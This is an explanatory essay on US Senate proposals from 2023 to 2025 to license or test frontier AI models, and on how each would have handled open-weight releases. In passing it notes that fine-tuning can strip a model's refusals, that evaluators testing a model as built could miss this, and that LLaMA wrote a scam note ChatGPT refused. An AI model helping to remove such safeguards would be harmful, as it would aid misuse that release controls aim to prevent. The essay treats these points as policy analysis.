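# Senate proposals to license or test frontier AI models, and what they would have meant for open weights

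## Open weights and the ways a law can control their release

Between 2023 and 2025, United States senators made four proposals to add a federal step before a developer could release a very powerful AI model. The first two were frameworks, short outlines of what a law should contain. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published one in September 2023, and Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published the other in April 2024. The other two were bills. Romney's group, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December 2024, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. None of the four reached a vote of the full Senate.

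The models in question are usually called frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, defines them as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition includes "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes come before anyone knows what a given model can do.

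Many developers keep their models on their own computers and sell access, while others publish their models for anyone to download. A rule about release matters most for the second group, because they cannot undo a release.

### What a developer publishes

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with the weights, enough hardware and some widely available software can run the model.

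A company that keeps its model's weights private can still serve millions of people through a chatbot or an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Because every request passes through the company's servers, the company can log it, filter the answer, close the account of someone who seems to be planning a crime, retrain the model or shut it down. A developer who publishes the weights gives up all of these controls, since users can run the model on their own machines, where nobody else sees what it is doing.

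Anderljung and colleagues use "open-source" for any model that is free to obtain online, even under a licence that restricts its use, and both Senate bills use "open source" without defining it. "Open weights" is more exact. It means that the developer has published the weights, whether or not it also published the code and training data.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, endorsed open release in July 2024. NTIA (2024) argued that open-weight models make AI tools more accessible to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals, and let developers adapt earlier work.

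Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because copies spread, and deleting the original download doesn't remove the copies on other people's disks. A court could order the large hosting sites to take the file down, which would put off casual users but do little about someone who already had the file or knew someone who did.

The other reason is that users can change the model. With some further training, known as fine-tuning, a user can give a model new skills or weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Filters that a company runs around a hosted model are not included with the weights. *Executive Order 14110*, the order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023, accounted for this. Its definition of a dangerous model included models that someone could easily modify to make dangerous, and it applied even where the developer had added safeguards against misuse.

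Any control meant to keep model weights out of the wrong hands has to work before release. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a safety standard under which developers would keep monitoring a model after release, repeat the risk assessment when new information emerged, and update the safeguards. A developer can do this with a hosted model, but once the weights are published, it may learn that the model is dangerous and have no means of acting on it.

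### Dangerous capabilities and the 10^26 threshold

The dangers that recur in these proposals are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. Under Executive Order 14110, a model had CBRN capability if it substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use such weapons. It had cyber capability if it enabled powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets.

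Any such definition needs a point of comparison, because a library also lowers the barrier to making a weapon or carrying out an attack a little. The 2024 bill would have used "baseline risk", meaning what a person could do towards a weapon or an attack without access to a model covered by the bill. A test would then measure how much more the person could do with the model.

Capability is hard to use as a legal trigger, though, because a developer can discover it only by testing a finished model, and the test may miss something. Lawmakers wanted a figure that a company could know beforehand, so they chose the amount of computation used in training. Computation is counted in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. An operation is called floating-point if the numbers can have fractional parts and integer if they are whole. Most of these proposals use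 a threshold of 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

That figure is a total, though it is easily confused with a speed. The same executive order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of that maximum.

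The 10^26 figure entered American policy through that order. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on models above the threshold. They had to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions.

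The order created no licence, so a company could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, thought that the reporting duty would still push companies towards testing and security, because none would want to look irresponsible to the regulator. That is plausible for a large company with a reputation to protect, but such pressure is much weaker than a power to block the release.

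When the order came out, its threshold was higher than any existing model had reached. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, knew of no public model that met it, although one appeared to meet the lower biological threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The 2024 bill had already used the same threshold, the 2025 bill adopted it eight months after the revocation, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described it as a standard trigger for extra scrutiny.

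*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) called the threshold of 10^26 operations arbitrary and pointed out that efficient training can produce capable models with modest computing power. Supporters of thresholds concede much of this. Anderljung and colleagues offered training compute as "an initial way" to find the models worth examining, and expected that good data and better algorithms would also matter. On that view, the threshold is a simple first filter that exempts other developers from the paperwork, not the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

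The threshold does that job only while few models exceed it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* assumes that the threshold will rise over time for this reason. If it stayed fixed, the number of models above it would grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of publicly available models over 10^26 at two in April 2025 and gave a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028.

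### Five ways to control a release

A threshold only sets which models a law covers. The law's treatment of those models depends on its design, and the proposals from these years fall into five types.

- A licence. The developer needs permission, and the model stays where it is until an agency grants it. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for release and, potentially, for development as well, in which case the permission would have to come before training.
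- An evaluation with power to prohibit. The developer tests the model and sends in the results, and an official may then forbid the release. The 2024 bill gave this power to a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department.
- Compulsory participation in testing without a pass mark. Under the 2025 bill, a developer could not release a model without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme and handing over what the department asked for. No test result, however bad, would have blocked the release.
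- Voluntary testing. The government offers to examine models and developers decide whether to accept. President Trump signed an executive order on these lines in June 2026, which, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported, encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release.
- A court order. The developer may release the model without asking anyone, and the government has to persuade a judge to stop it.

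The designs can overlap. The 2024 bill, for instance, also let the Attorney General go to a federal district court to enforce it.

For open weights, the main difference between requiring a license and requiring the government to get a court order is what happens when the government does nothing. If a licensing agency is slow or short of staff, the weights stay private. If the government needs a court order to block a release, the developer can publish the weights before the government acts. This difference matters less for a hosted model, because an official who acts a month late can still have the service shut down. Once weights are published, it is too late to stop their release.

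That is the best argument for putting the control early, but a serious argument against it is that every model above a compute threshold would have to wait, even though most may turn out to be harmless. The delay would cost a large company some money, but a university group or a start-up may not be able to afford it, and those are the people NTIA had in mind when it praised open weights. Anderljung and colleagues, who wanted regulation, still warned that a badly balanced regime could stifle innovation. NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models and hold off on mandatory restrictions. The disagreement is partly about evidence, because people who think a dangerous open model is close will accept more delay to catch it than people who think it is remote.

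### How a Senate proposal advances or dies

Senators publish a framework to show colleagues and companies what they have in mind. It has no standing in Congress, no bill number and no operative text, and nobody can vote on it. It also leaves gaps that a bill has to fill, such as who must apply and what happens if they do not.

A senator introduces a bill by submitting it to the clerks on the Senate floor. The bill gets a number and normally goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its main subject. The 2024 bill (S. 5616) and the 2025 bill (S. 2938) both went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (the Commerce Committee). The committee's chair, always a member of the majority party, has most of the power at this stage. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair picks the ones that get attention, according to the Congressional Research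 Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

The committee may hold a hearing on a bill the chair favours, where witnesses argue over its merits, but it doesn't have to. The important step is the markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill to the full Senate. A reported bill joins a calendar of measures that the Senate may take up, though many are never taken up.

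Getting to a final vote is harder still. The Senate must first agree to consider the bill, and debate has no time limit unless senators vote to impose one. That vote, called cloture, usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass. After that, the House of Representatives must pass the same text, and the president can sign it or let it become law unsigned. If the president vetoes it, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the veto.

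The Senate can put a bill directly on the calendar without sending it to a committee. A sponsor can also try to attach a stalled proposal to a bill that is moving, because Senate amendments usually do not have to relate to the bill they amend. A bill stuck in committee therefore still has a small chance of passing until that Congress ends.

Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end expires (Library of Congress, 2020). A sponsor can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts from the beginning. The 2024 bill was introduced on 19 December 2024, during the lame-duck session, which is the period between the November election and the start of the new Congress (Beth and Tollestrup, 2014). The new Congress began on 3 January, so the bill had only fifteen days to pass. The 2025 bill had much more time, since its Congress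 does not end until January 2027.

### An example model

The proposals are easier to compare when applied to the same hypothetical case, called the example model here. It is a general-purpose model trained with 2×10^26 operations, which is twice the usual threshold and about thirty times the figure that *Data-Centric AI Governance* gives for Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. It can give someone trying to make a biological weapon much more help than textbooks and a search engine could. Its developer intends to post the weights online, free for anyone to download.

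The first question is whether a proposal covers the model. A rule based on compute alone would cover it, but would miss a model trained with 0.9×10^26 operations that had the same knowledge of pathogens. A rule based on capability would depend on someone discovering the capability in time.

A law written around sales or commercial services might not count publishing weights for free download as deployment. Both Senate bills closed that gap with nearly identical definitions of "deploy," which cover releasing a model, selling it or otherwise providing access to it outside the developer's custody, and expressly include open-source release.

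It also matters who decides whether the example model can be released. An office in the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy, a new agency and a federal judge would each bring different expertise and instincts to the decision. Whoever decides would need a test, which either the developer or the government might run, and which might have a pass mark or only produce a report. Testing the model as the developer built it could also miss what it will do after someone else retrains it.

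These controls can fail if the developer is free to release the weights before the government finishes its review. Some laws impose a standstill, which requires the developer to wait while the government reviews the model. Without one, a 90-day review of the example model could end in a firm prohibition on weights that had been online since day one.

The last control is the penalty. The 2024 bill set fines of up to $1 million a day and, for anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model, up to ten years in prison. The 2025 bill set fines of at least $1 million a day. A daily fine suits a service that a company can switch off, but it is less clear how a court would count the days for a developer who published weights once and cannot recall them.

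## The Hawley–Blumenthal licensing framework of September 2023

The first of the four proposals is one page long. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, published their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act on 8 September 2023. They wanted companies that develop models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to hold a licence from a new oversight body. The framework does not mention open-source models, although the two senators had spent part of that summer on the subject.

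Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The subcommittee held hearings on AI in May, July and September 2023, and most of the ideas in the framework came up at the first two.

### Altman's call for licences

At the first hearing, on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested "licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above some threshold of capability, according to the U.S. Senate's record. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, liked the idea and compared it to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He asked Altman whether AI tools should need a licence too and whether Congress should create an agency to oversee them, and Altman said yes to both.

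Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of AI companies, also wanted an agency. He proposed that independent scientists examine models before wide release, much as drugs go through clinical trials before they are sold.

IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, was the only witness who opposed a new agency. She wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. When Graham pressed her on licences, she conceded that some tools might need one. Her approach would have done little about dangerous open weights, because someone who downloads weights to make a weapon, unlike a bank or a hospital, would ignore rules on how to use them.

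Pirate Wires (2023) reported that Altman would ideally have applied licences to larger companies such as Google and OpenAI and exempted smaller, open-source models. He linked licensing to progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across most kinds of work. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) likewise reported that he wanted oversight of the few companies able to train the largest models. The most capable models were closed in May 2023, so it was easy to treat "small" and "open" as the same category. An exemption for small open models does not settle how a large open model, such as the example model, should be treated.

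### The letter to Meta

Three weeks later, on 6 June, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the company's LLaMA model. In February, Meta had let approved researchers download the model's weights. Within days, someone had put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

The senators began the argument in their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) by accepting that outsiders with a full copy of a model could do research and find flaws that a closed system would hide. They also accepted that keeping AI expertise in a few companies could stifle competition and "further entrench incumbent tech firms". But they objected that LLaMA would always be available to criminals, whereas a developer can update a centralised model when people abuse it. They limited this judgement to "this stage of technology's development".

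The senators then accused Meta of releasing LLaMA without any meaningful risk assessment and asked it nine questions, several of them about the weights. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted those people, and whether it had considered offering an API or a restricted environment on its own computers instead. They also asked whether Meta had a policy of withholding models that were highly capable at particular tasks or had a large number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Later proposals would choose between capability and size as their trigger.

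The harms named in the letter were fraud, spam, malware, harassment, privacy violations and obscene material. The letter did not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The senators' main demonstration was a request for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money. ChatGPT refused, and LLaMA wrote it. This showed that LLaMA had weaker safeguards, but it was poor evidence of a dangerous capability, because a fraudster can write such a note without help and the model would at most let him write more of them.

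Supporters of open source took the letter as a warning to other developers. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called it a threat to open source and part of a "politics of intimidation" in *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. He added that companies selling closed models would sometimes be glad to see open competitors disappear. However, the letter contained only questions. Meta did not have to withdraw anything, and it published a second version of LLaMA the following month.

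### Amodei, Bengio and Russell on open release

Weapons came up at the hearing of 25 July, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified that his company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google. Amodei said existing models could supply some of this knowledge, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from those models, he concluded that there was a substantial risk that later ones could supply all of it within two to three years.

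He presented this as a forecast. The company had found early signs of the capability in 2023, and the rest of the forecast assumed that models would keep improving at the same rate. He wanted new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release, with outside testers and government national security experts taking part. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests.

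Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist whose work helped found modern AI, asked for licences for people and organisations. He worried that published weights are cheap to fine-tune, for example into an internet troll during an election, while training a large model might cost a hundred million dollars. When Blumenthal invited him to suggest fixes, he said that one immediate fix was "to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". This was the closest anyone at the hearing came to calling for an end to open release.

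Near the end, Blumenthal raised open source directly. He called it a complicated issue and "an extraordinary resource", then described how a group had made a version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to produce sexual images of people without their consent.

Bengio answered that he had defended open source for his whole career and that only a tiny minority of open code was dangerous. He wanted the government to define what counted as dangerous, revise the definition as the technology changed, and have future releases evaluated against it. He repeated a question from fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software.

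Amodei was more measured about the open models already available. He thought their risks were "relatively limited" and that small and medium-sized models could stay open. He worried about large future models, because their developers would have no control over them after release. He allowed that developers might find ways to make safeguards harder to remove, and suggested that the senators challenge advocates of open release to do so.

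Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer built a bomb with it, a warning on the packet would not excuse the company from liability. He had earlier proposed that the government force companies to recall systems that broke certain rules, such as a ban on helping terrorists build biological weapons. Nobody can recall published weights, so for open models his proposal leaves only liability and the deterrent effect of a lawsuit.

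All three witnesses wanted some check before a dangerous model became public, but they wanted different ones. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing, does not show either senator choosing among these checks.

### The text of the framework

Six weeks later the senators published their outline. Its first part, on licensing, applies to companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for "high-risk situations (e.g., facial recognition)". These companies would register with an independent oversight body and give it information about their models. To get a licence they would have to maintain "risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance, and adverse incident reporting programs".

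The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licenses. It would also monitor AI's economic effects and cooperate with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general. Its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules, because Blumenthal worried that companies would capture their regulator. In July, he had raised the same concern as a reason to let private citizens sue as well.

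The second part, on legal accountability, would let people harmed by an AI system sue its maker. Congress would also clarify that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. The third part, on national security, calls for export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to limit the transfer of "advanced A.I. models" and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.

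The fourth part, on transparency, would require developers to disclose a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. Providers would watermark deepfakes or mark them by other technical means, and the oversight body would run a public database of models and incidents. The fifth part, on consumers and children, would require "safety brakes" on high-risk uses, such as notice that an AI is making a decision and a right to have a human review it.

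Most of these duties depend on a company still operating the system. Someone running downloaded weights can leave out the watermark, and Bengio had warned in July that not everyone with an open model would obey a labelling law. A developer can report an incident only if it hears about it. For open weights, the licence and the restriction on transfers matter most.

The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal published the framework as an outline, so it is no surprise that much is missing. The gaps happen to fall where open weights are concerned, however:

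- There is no threshold, in computation or in capability. The only guide to "sophisticated" is GPT-4.
- It is unclear whether the licence would cover a company, a single model, a training run or a release.
- "Deployment" has no definition, so a company could argue that posting weights for free was research and not deployment.
- There is no statement of who runs the tests, what they look for, or what happens after a bad result.
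- Someone who retrains a licensed company's open model might need a licence too, or might not.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that the government would have to define the key elements before it could properly license anyone.

The four conditions for a licence also leave out security, even though the senators had written to Meta about a leak and Amodei had testified about the danger of criminals or foreign states stealing models. A company could apparently meet all four and still store its weights carelessly, although a regulator might have read security into "risk management". The 2023 executive order, issued seven weeks after the framework, explicitly requested information from companies about security.

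### Would licences protect incumbents and end open models?

Anderljung and colleagues had made the fullest case for licensing that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once people have access to it, and the capabilities spread quickly to others. All three are reasons to act before release, and the last two apply most strongly to open weights. The paper described self-regulation by companies as a useful but insufficient start.

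Licensing would have relied on tests of the models, and Amodei's testimony shows how uncertain those tests were. He described the science as in its infancy and said that without good measurement the whole regulatory apparatus would become "a rubber stamp". Blumenthal recalled hearing from him that one company had used graduate students for the kind of biological testing that Anthropic had given to leading experts. Under the framework, both companies would have counted as having a testing programme. A licensing body in 2023 would therefore have been approving models on weak evidence, although this does not defeat the case for licensing.

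Opponents objected mainly that licences would protect the leading companies and end open models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023 that open development was better than leaving AI to a handful of companies working in secret. At the end of October he signed a joint statement on AI safety and openness organised by Mozilla. The signatories granted that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power.

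Blumenthal and Hawley had themselves raised the worry about incumbents in June, so they could not easily dismiss it. In July Hawley went further and called control of AI by a few companies and governments "a huge, huge problem". Licences cost money. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, which a start-up with a year's funding cannot easily do.

The strength of this objection depends on where the licensing duty begins. A company that can spend a hundred million dollars training a model can also pay to test it, so a duty that began at that level would fall mostly on incumbents and affect very few newcomers. The objection gets stronger if the threshold stays fixed while training becomes cheaper, because smaller developers would reach it each year. The senators named GPT-4 and did not say whether the standard would rise. If Sastry and colleagues were right that no public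 model had reached 10^26 operations, GPT-4 was below that figure, and a duty that started with GPT-4 would have caught more models than the thresholds in later proposals.

The companies' positions are weak evidence either way because none of them was neutral, though their arguments could still be sound. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to closed models and supported checks that would have burdened open models more. Meta gave its models away and opposed such checks, and according to the senators' letter, LeCun had described open models as key to Meta's commercial success.

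Under this framework, a developer planning to publish weights could still have managed its risks, tested the model, documented its data and reported any incidents it heard about, so the claim that licences would end open models overstates the framework's effect. But no open-weight release could have qualified if the oversight body had also required developers to be able to monitor users, withdraw a model or switch it off. Russell's recall proposal would have had that effect if Congress had made it a condition of the licence. The future of large open models would therefore have depended on rules still to be written.

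At the September hearing, four days after the framework came out, Microsoft president Brad Smith suggested a different target for licensing. Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) reported that Smith wanted the government to license cloud infrastructure providers to ensure that models are deployed safely. Such a rule could reach models running in large data centres but would miss those running on users' own hardware, and the ability to run models that way is a large part of why people want open weights.

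### The example model under the framework

The framework would almost certainly have covered the example model, which is general-purpose and used more training computation than GPT-4. The only doubt is whether the rule would have applied if the developer were a university or a loose group of volunteers, because the senators wrote of "companies".

Covering the example model would not have been enough to stop its release. If the licence belongs to the company, a developer could register, show that it has the four programmes and receive its licence. It could then test the model, discover that it can help with a biological weapon, record the result and publish the weights. The framework's text does not forbid this. The oversight body might later decide that the company had managed its risks badly and revoke the licence, but the weights would already be public.

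If each model had needed its own licence, the oversight body could have stopped the release, but only if Congress had given it the power to refuse a licence, set the grounds for refusal and required the developer to wait for a decision.

The wording fits a company licence better, since the body would audit "companies seeking licenses" and the conditions are programmes that a developer maintains. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described the framework as restricting work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, published by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the plan, also treated the licence as a requirement for companies developing such models. On that reading, the control applies before training and may have no effect when a model is released.

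The restriction on transfers to China and Russia might have affected open weights more. People in those countries can download any weights that are publicly available, so a strict ban on transferring advanced models there would amount to a ban on publishing them. The senators probably did not intend this. American export rules have generally not applied to software and technology that is already public, and the framework does not propose to change that.

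Their other statements suggest they would have wanted some way to hold back the example model. They had criticised Meta for releasing a much weaker model without assessing its risks, and in July Blumenthal said he found the comparison with nuclear bombs "apt". But they had also praised open source in writing, and Blumenthal still called it a complicated issue. They seem to have wanted a dangerous open model reviewed before release. There is much less reason to think they wanted to end open release for every model at the level of GPT-4.

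Hawley and Blumenthal never had to settle the question. At the September 2023 hearing, Blumenthal called the framework "a blueprint for a path forward to achieve legislation" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). He hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023), but neither senator had produced a licensing bill by then. In May 2025 Altman appeared before the Senate again, with other technology executives, urging a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Hawley and Blumenthal returned to frontier models in September 2025 with a bill that required testing but no licence.

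## The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework of April 2024

The second licensing plan appeared on 16 April 2024, seven months after the Hawley–Blumenthal outline. Its sponsors were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats. They sent the two-page framework with a letter to Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and the three senators who ran the Senate's AI working group with him. Unlike the Hawley–Blumenthal outline, the framework would have required developers to get a licence for open release.

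Their plan was also narrower, covering only the "extreme risks" of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. The letter that the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024) published with the framework left disinformation, fraud, bias and lost jobs to other legislation. Romney had already said at a Senate hearing that he was "in the camp of being more terrified about AI", according to KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*.

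Much of the letter's evidence concerned future risks. It quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had testified that a small group with powerful enough AI tools could one day develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat in secret. The senators conceded that a dedicated person, especially one with some expertise, could already find much of the relevant information online, but they worried about a single tool that gathered it and gave it to non-experts who typed simple questions. They also cited a test in which a language model produced instructions for a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Oddly, the framework's list of four risks omits radiological weapons, unless the senators thought "nuclear" covered them.

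### Which models counted as frontier models

A frontier model had to be trained using more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's executive order. It also had to be either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

A model had to meet both conditions, so the second could only reduce the number of models covered. A system trained with 3×10^26 operations that did nothing except forecast the weather would have been exempt. Specialised models in the four listed fields were covered only if they also met the compute threshold. The senators did not copy the executive order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. A model built to design viruses, trained on genetic sequences with 10^24 operations, would therefore have fallen under the order's reporting rules but outside the framework.

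The senators said in their press release, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Jack Reed), that the plan covered only models "still yet to be developed". No known public model had passed 10^26 operations, so no company would have needed a licence for a product it already sold. Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal, by contrast, had started from GPT-4, an existing model.

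The framework does not explain how to count computation when someone retrains an existing model, and either way of counting would affect open weights in a way the senators probably did not want. If the count includes the original training, anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model becomes a frontier developer, who must notify the government before starting and get a licence before sharing the result. If the count includes only the new training, someone could take an open model that the government had judged safe, train it further on virology papers and publish it without asking anyone.

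### From the sale of computing power to release

The framework sets rules for three stages of a model's development and use, and the first stage begins with companies that sell or rent computing hardware. These companies would report large purchases or heavy use for AI development to the overseer and verify their customers' identities, particularly those of foreign customers. The overseer could then learn about a training run even if the developer did not report it. It would learn little about people running downloaded weights, because running a model takes far less computation than training it.

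At the second stage, before starting any training run, the developer would tell the overseer that it was developing a frontier model. It would not need permission to train, but it would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and meet cybersecurity standards to keep anyone from stealing the model or leaking it "prematurely". The 2023 framework had no such requirement. Security would matter even for a model the developer planned to publish, because a leak could release it before the overseer had decided whether to license it.

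At the third stage, before release, the developer would undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence. The evaluation "would only consider" whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks, so an official could not refuse a licence because a model was biased or might put people out of work. This restriction addresses a common fear that a regulator with power over release will gradually use it for other purposes.

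The framework would make developers who need a licence wait for a decision before releasing a model, but it sets no deadline for that decision.

### A licence to publish weights

The most unusual part of the framework is its tiered licence, under which the overseer would decide whether a developer could release a model and how widely. The text gives only examples: "frontier models with low risk could be licensed for open-source deployment", while higher-risk models could be licensed for "vetted customers or limited public use". None of the other three Senate proposals explicitly makes open release a permission that the government grants.

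Tiered licences would give officials a middle option for a model they are unsure about. With a single kind of licence, they would have to choose between keeping a useful model off the market and letting its developer post its weights online. With tiers, they could let hospitals, laboratories and other known customers use the model while they learned more about it, then widen the licence later. The developer could start to recover its costs in the meantime. People who need the weights themselves would lose out, such as researchers who study a model's inner workings or companies that cannot send their data to someone else's servers.

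It is less clear where an ordinary chatbot belongs. Anyone can sign up for ChatGPT, so its users are not vetted customers, but OpenAI keeps the weights. "Limited public use" might cover this kind of access, or it might mean something stricter, in which case the framework would have restricted the main product of every closed developer whose model was above low risk.

More than a year later, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) criticised the framework from the open-source side, quoting its sentence about low-risk models as an example of proposals that would hold back open models. Brooks had led public policy at Stability AI, whose image generator Blumenthal complained about in 2023. He argued that the law should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that cannot be reduced by cheaper measures,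 such as checks by companies that sell fertiliser or synthetic biology services. He added that licensing favours closed developers, who can comply more easily because they control how people use their models.

The framework sets no penalties and puts no duty on people who download models, so Brooks was wrong about it when he also wrote that such proposals would criminalise uploading and even downloading open models. His point about evidence is better. In August 2025 he judged that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage, and he did not think speculation about later models could justify restrictions.

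If Brooks was right about the risk, though, the overseer should have put those models in the lowest tier and licensed them for open release. The real disagreement is about a model whose risk nobody can yet estimate. Brooks would let the developer publish it, if necessary after an outside evaluation and a documented decision, while the framework would have required it to stay private until the overseer was satisfied. Brooks accepts that it may be impossible to withdraw an open model once someone discovers a dangerous capability. That is a good reason to wait if tests have shown some sign of weapons capability, but a much weaker one if they have shown none, because waiting would then impose a certain delay to guard against a danger that is only a guess.

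The idea of tiers has outlasted the framework. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a tiered approach to open-weight models, and criticizes the common tendency to treat openness as a goal in itself when the conditions for safe openness are unproven.

### The example model under the tiers

The example model meets the definition because it is general-purpose and used 2×10^26 operations. Its developer would have had to notify the overseer before training and get a licence before release. A model that gives real help with a biological weapon is not low risk on any ordinary reading, so the developer could not have posted the weights, but it might still have received a licence to serve vetted customers. The 2023 framework could have allowed the same model's release under a company licence, while the 2024 framework, as written, would probably have kept the weights private.

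However, the result depends on how the overseer measures risk. The evaluation looks at safeguards, and the developer may have trained the example model to refuse questions about pathogens. If evaluators tested the model as the developer built it, they would see it refuse and might put it in the lowest tier, even though users could fine-tune the refusals away. The framework has no equivalent of the executive order's rule that safeguards do not exempt a dangerous model.

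The framework also doesn't specify who would set the tiers. Congress could write them into the law, or the overseer could set them by regulation and revise them as the technology changed. Nor is there a baseline for "low risk". A model might add a lot to what someone could learn from textbooks but very little to what they could learn from an open model already online.

The framework also doesn't address what happens if the overseer changes its mind after licensing an open release. The senators wanted to re-evaluate the requirements regularly, which makes sense for a hosted model. But if the overseer withdrew a licence for open release, the developer could only take down its own copy and stop publishing new versions, so in practice the licence would be permanent. An overseer who understood this would have a reason to grant few such licences and to start most models in a stricter tier.

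"Vetted customers" is also ambiguous. It could mean customers who send requests to the developer's servers or customers who receive a copy of the weights, which could then leak as LLaMA's did. The framework applies its cybersecurity standards to developers but does not extend them to anyone who receives a copy.

The framework also doesn't address models from other countries. If a foreign company trained the example model on its own hardware abroad and published it there, Americans could still download it.

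### Who would have judged the models

The senators listed four candidates for the overseer and left the choice to Congress. Any of them would need AI scientists and engineers, as well as specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, whom other agencies could lend. The specialists would judge whether a model's answers would work in practice. A computer scientist might not be able to tell, for example, whether a recipe for a pathogen would work in a laboratory.

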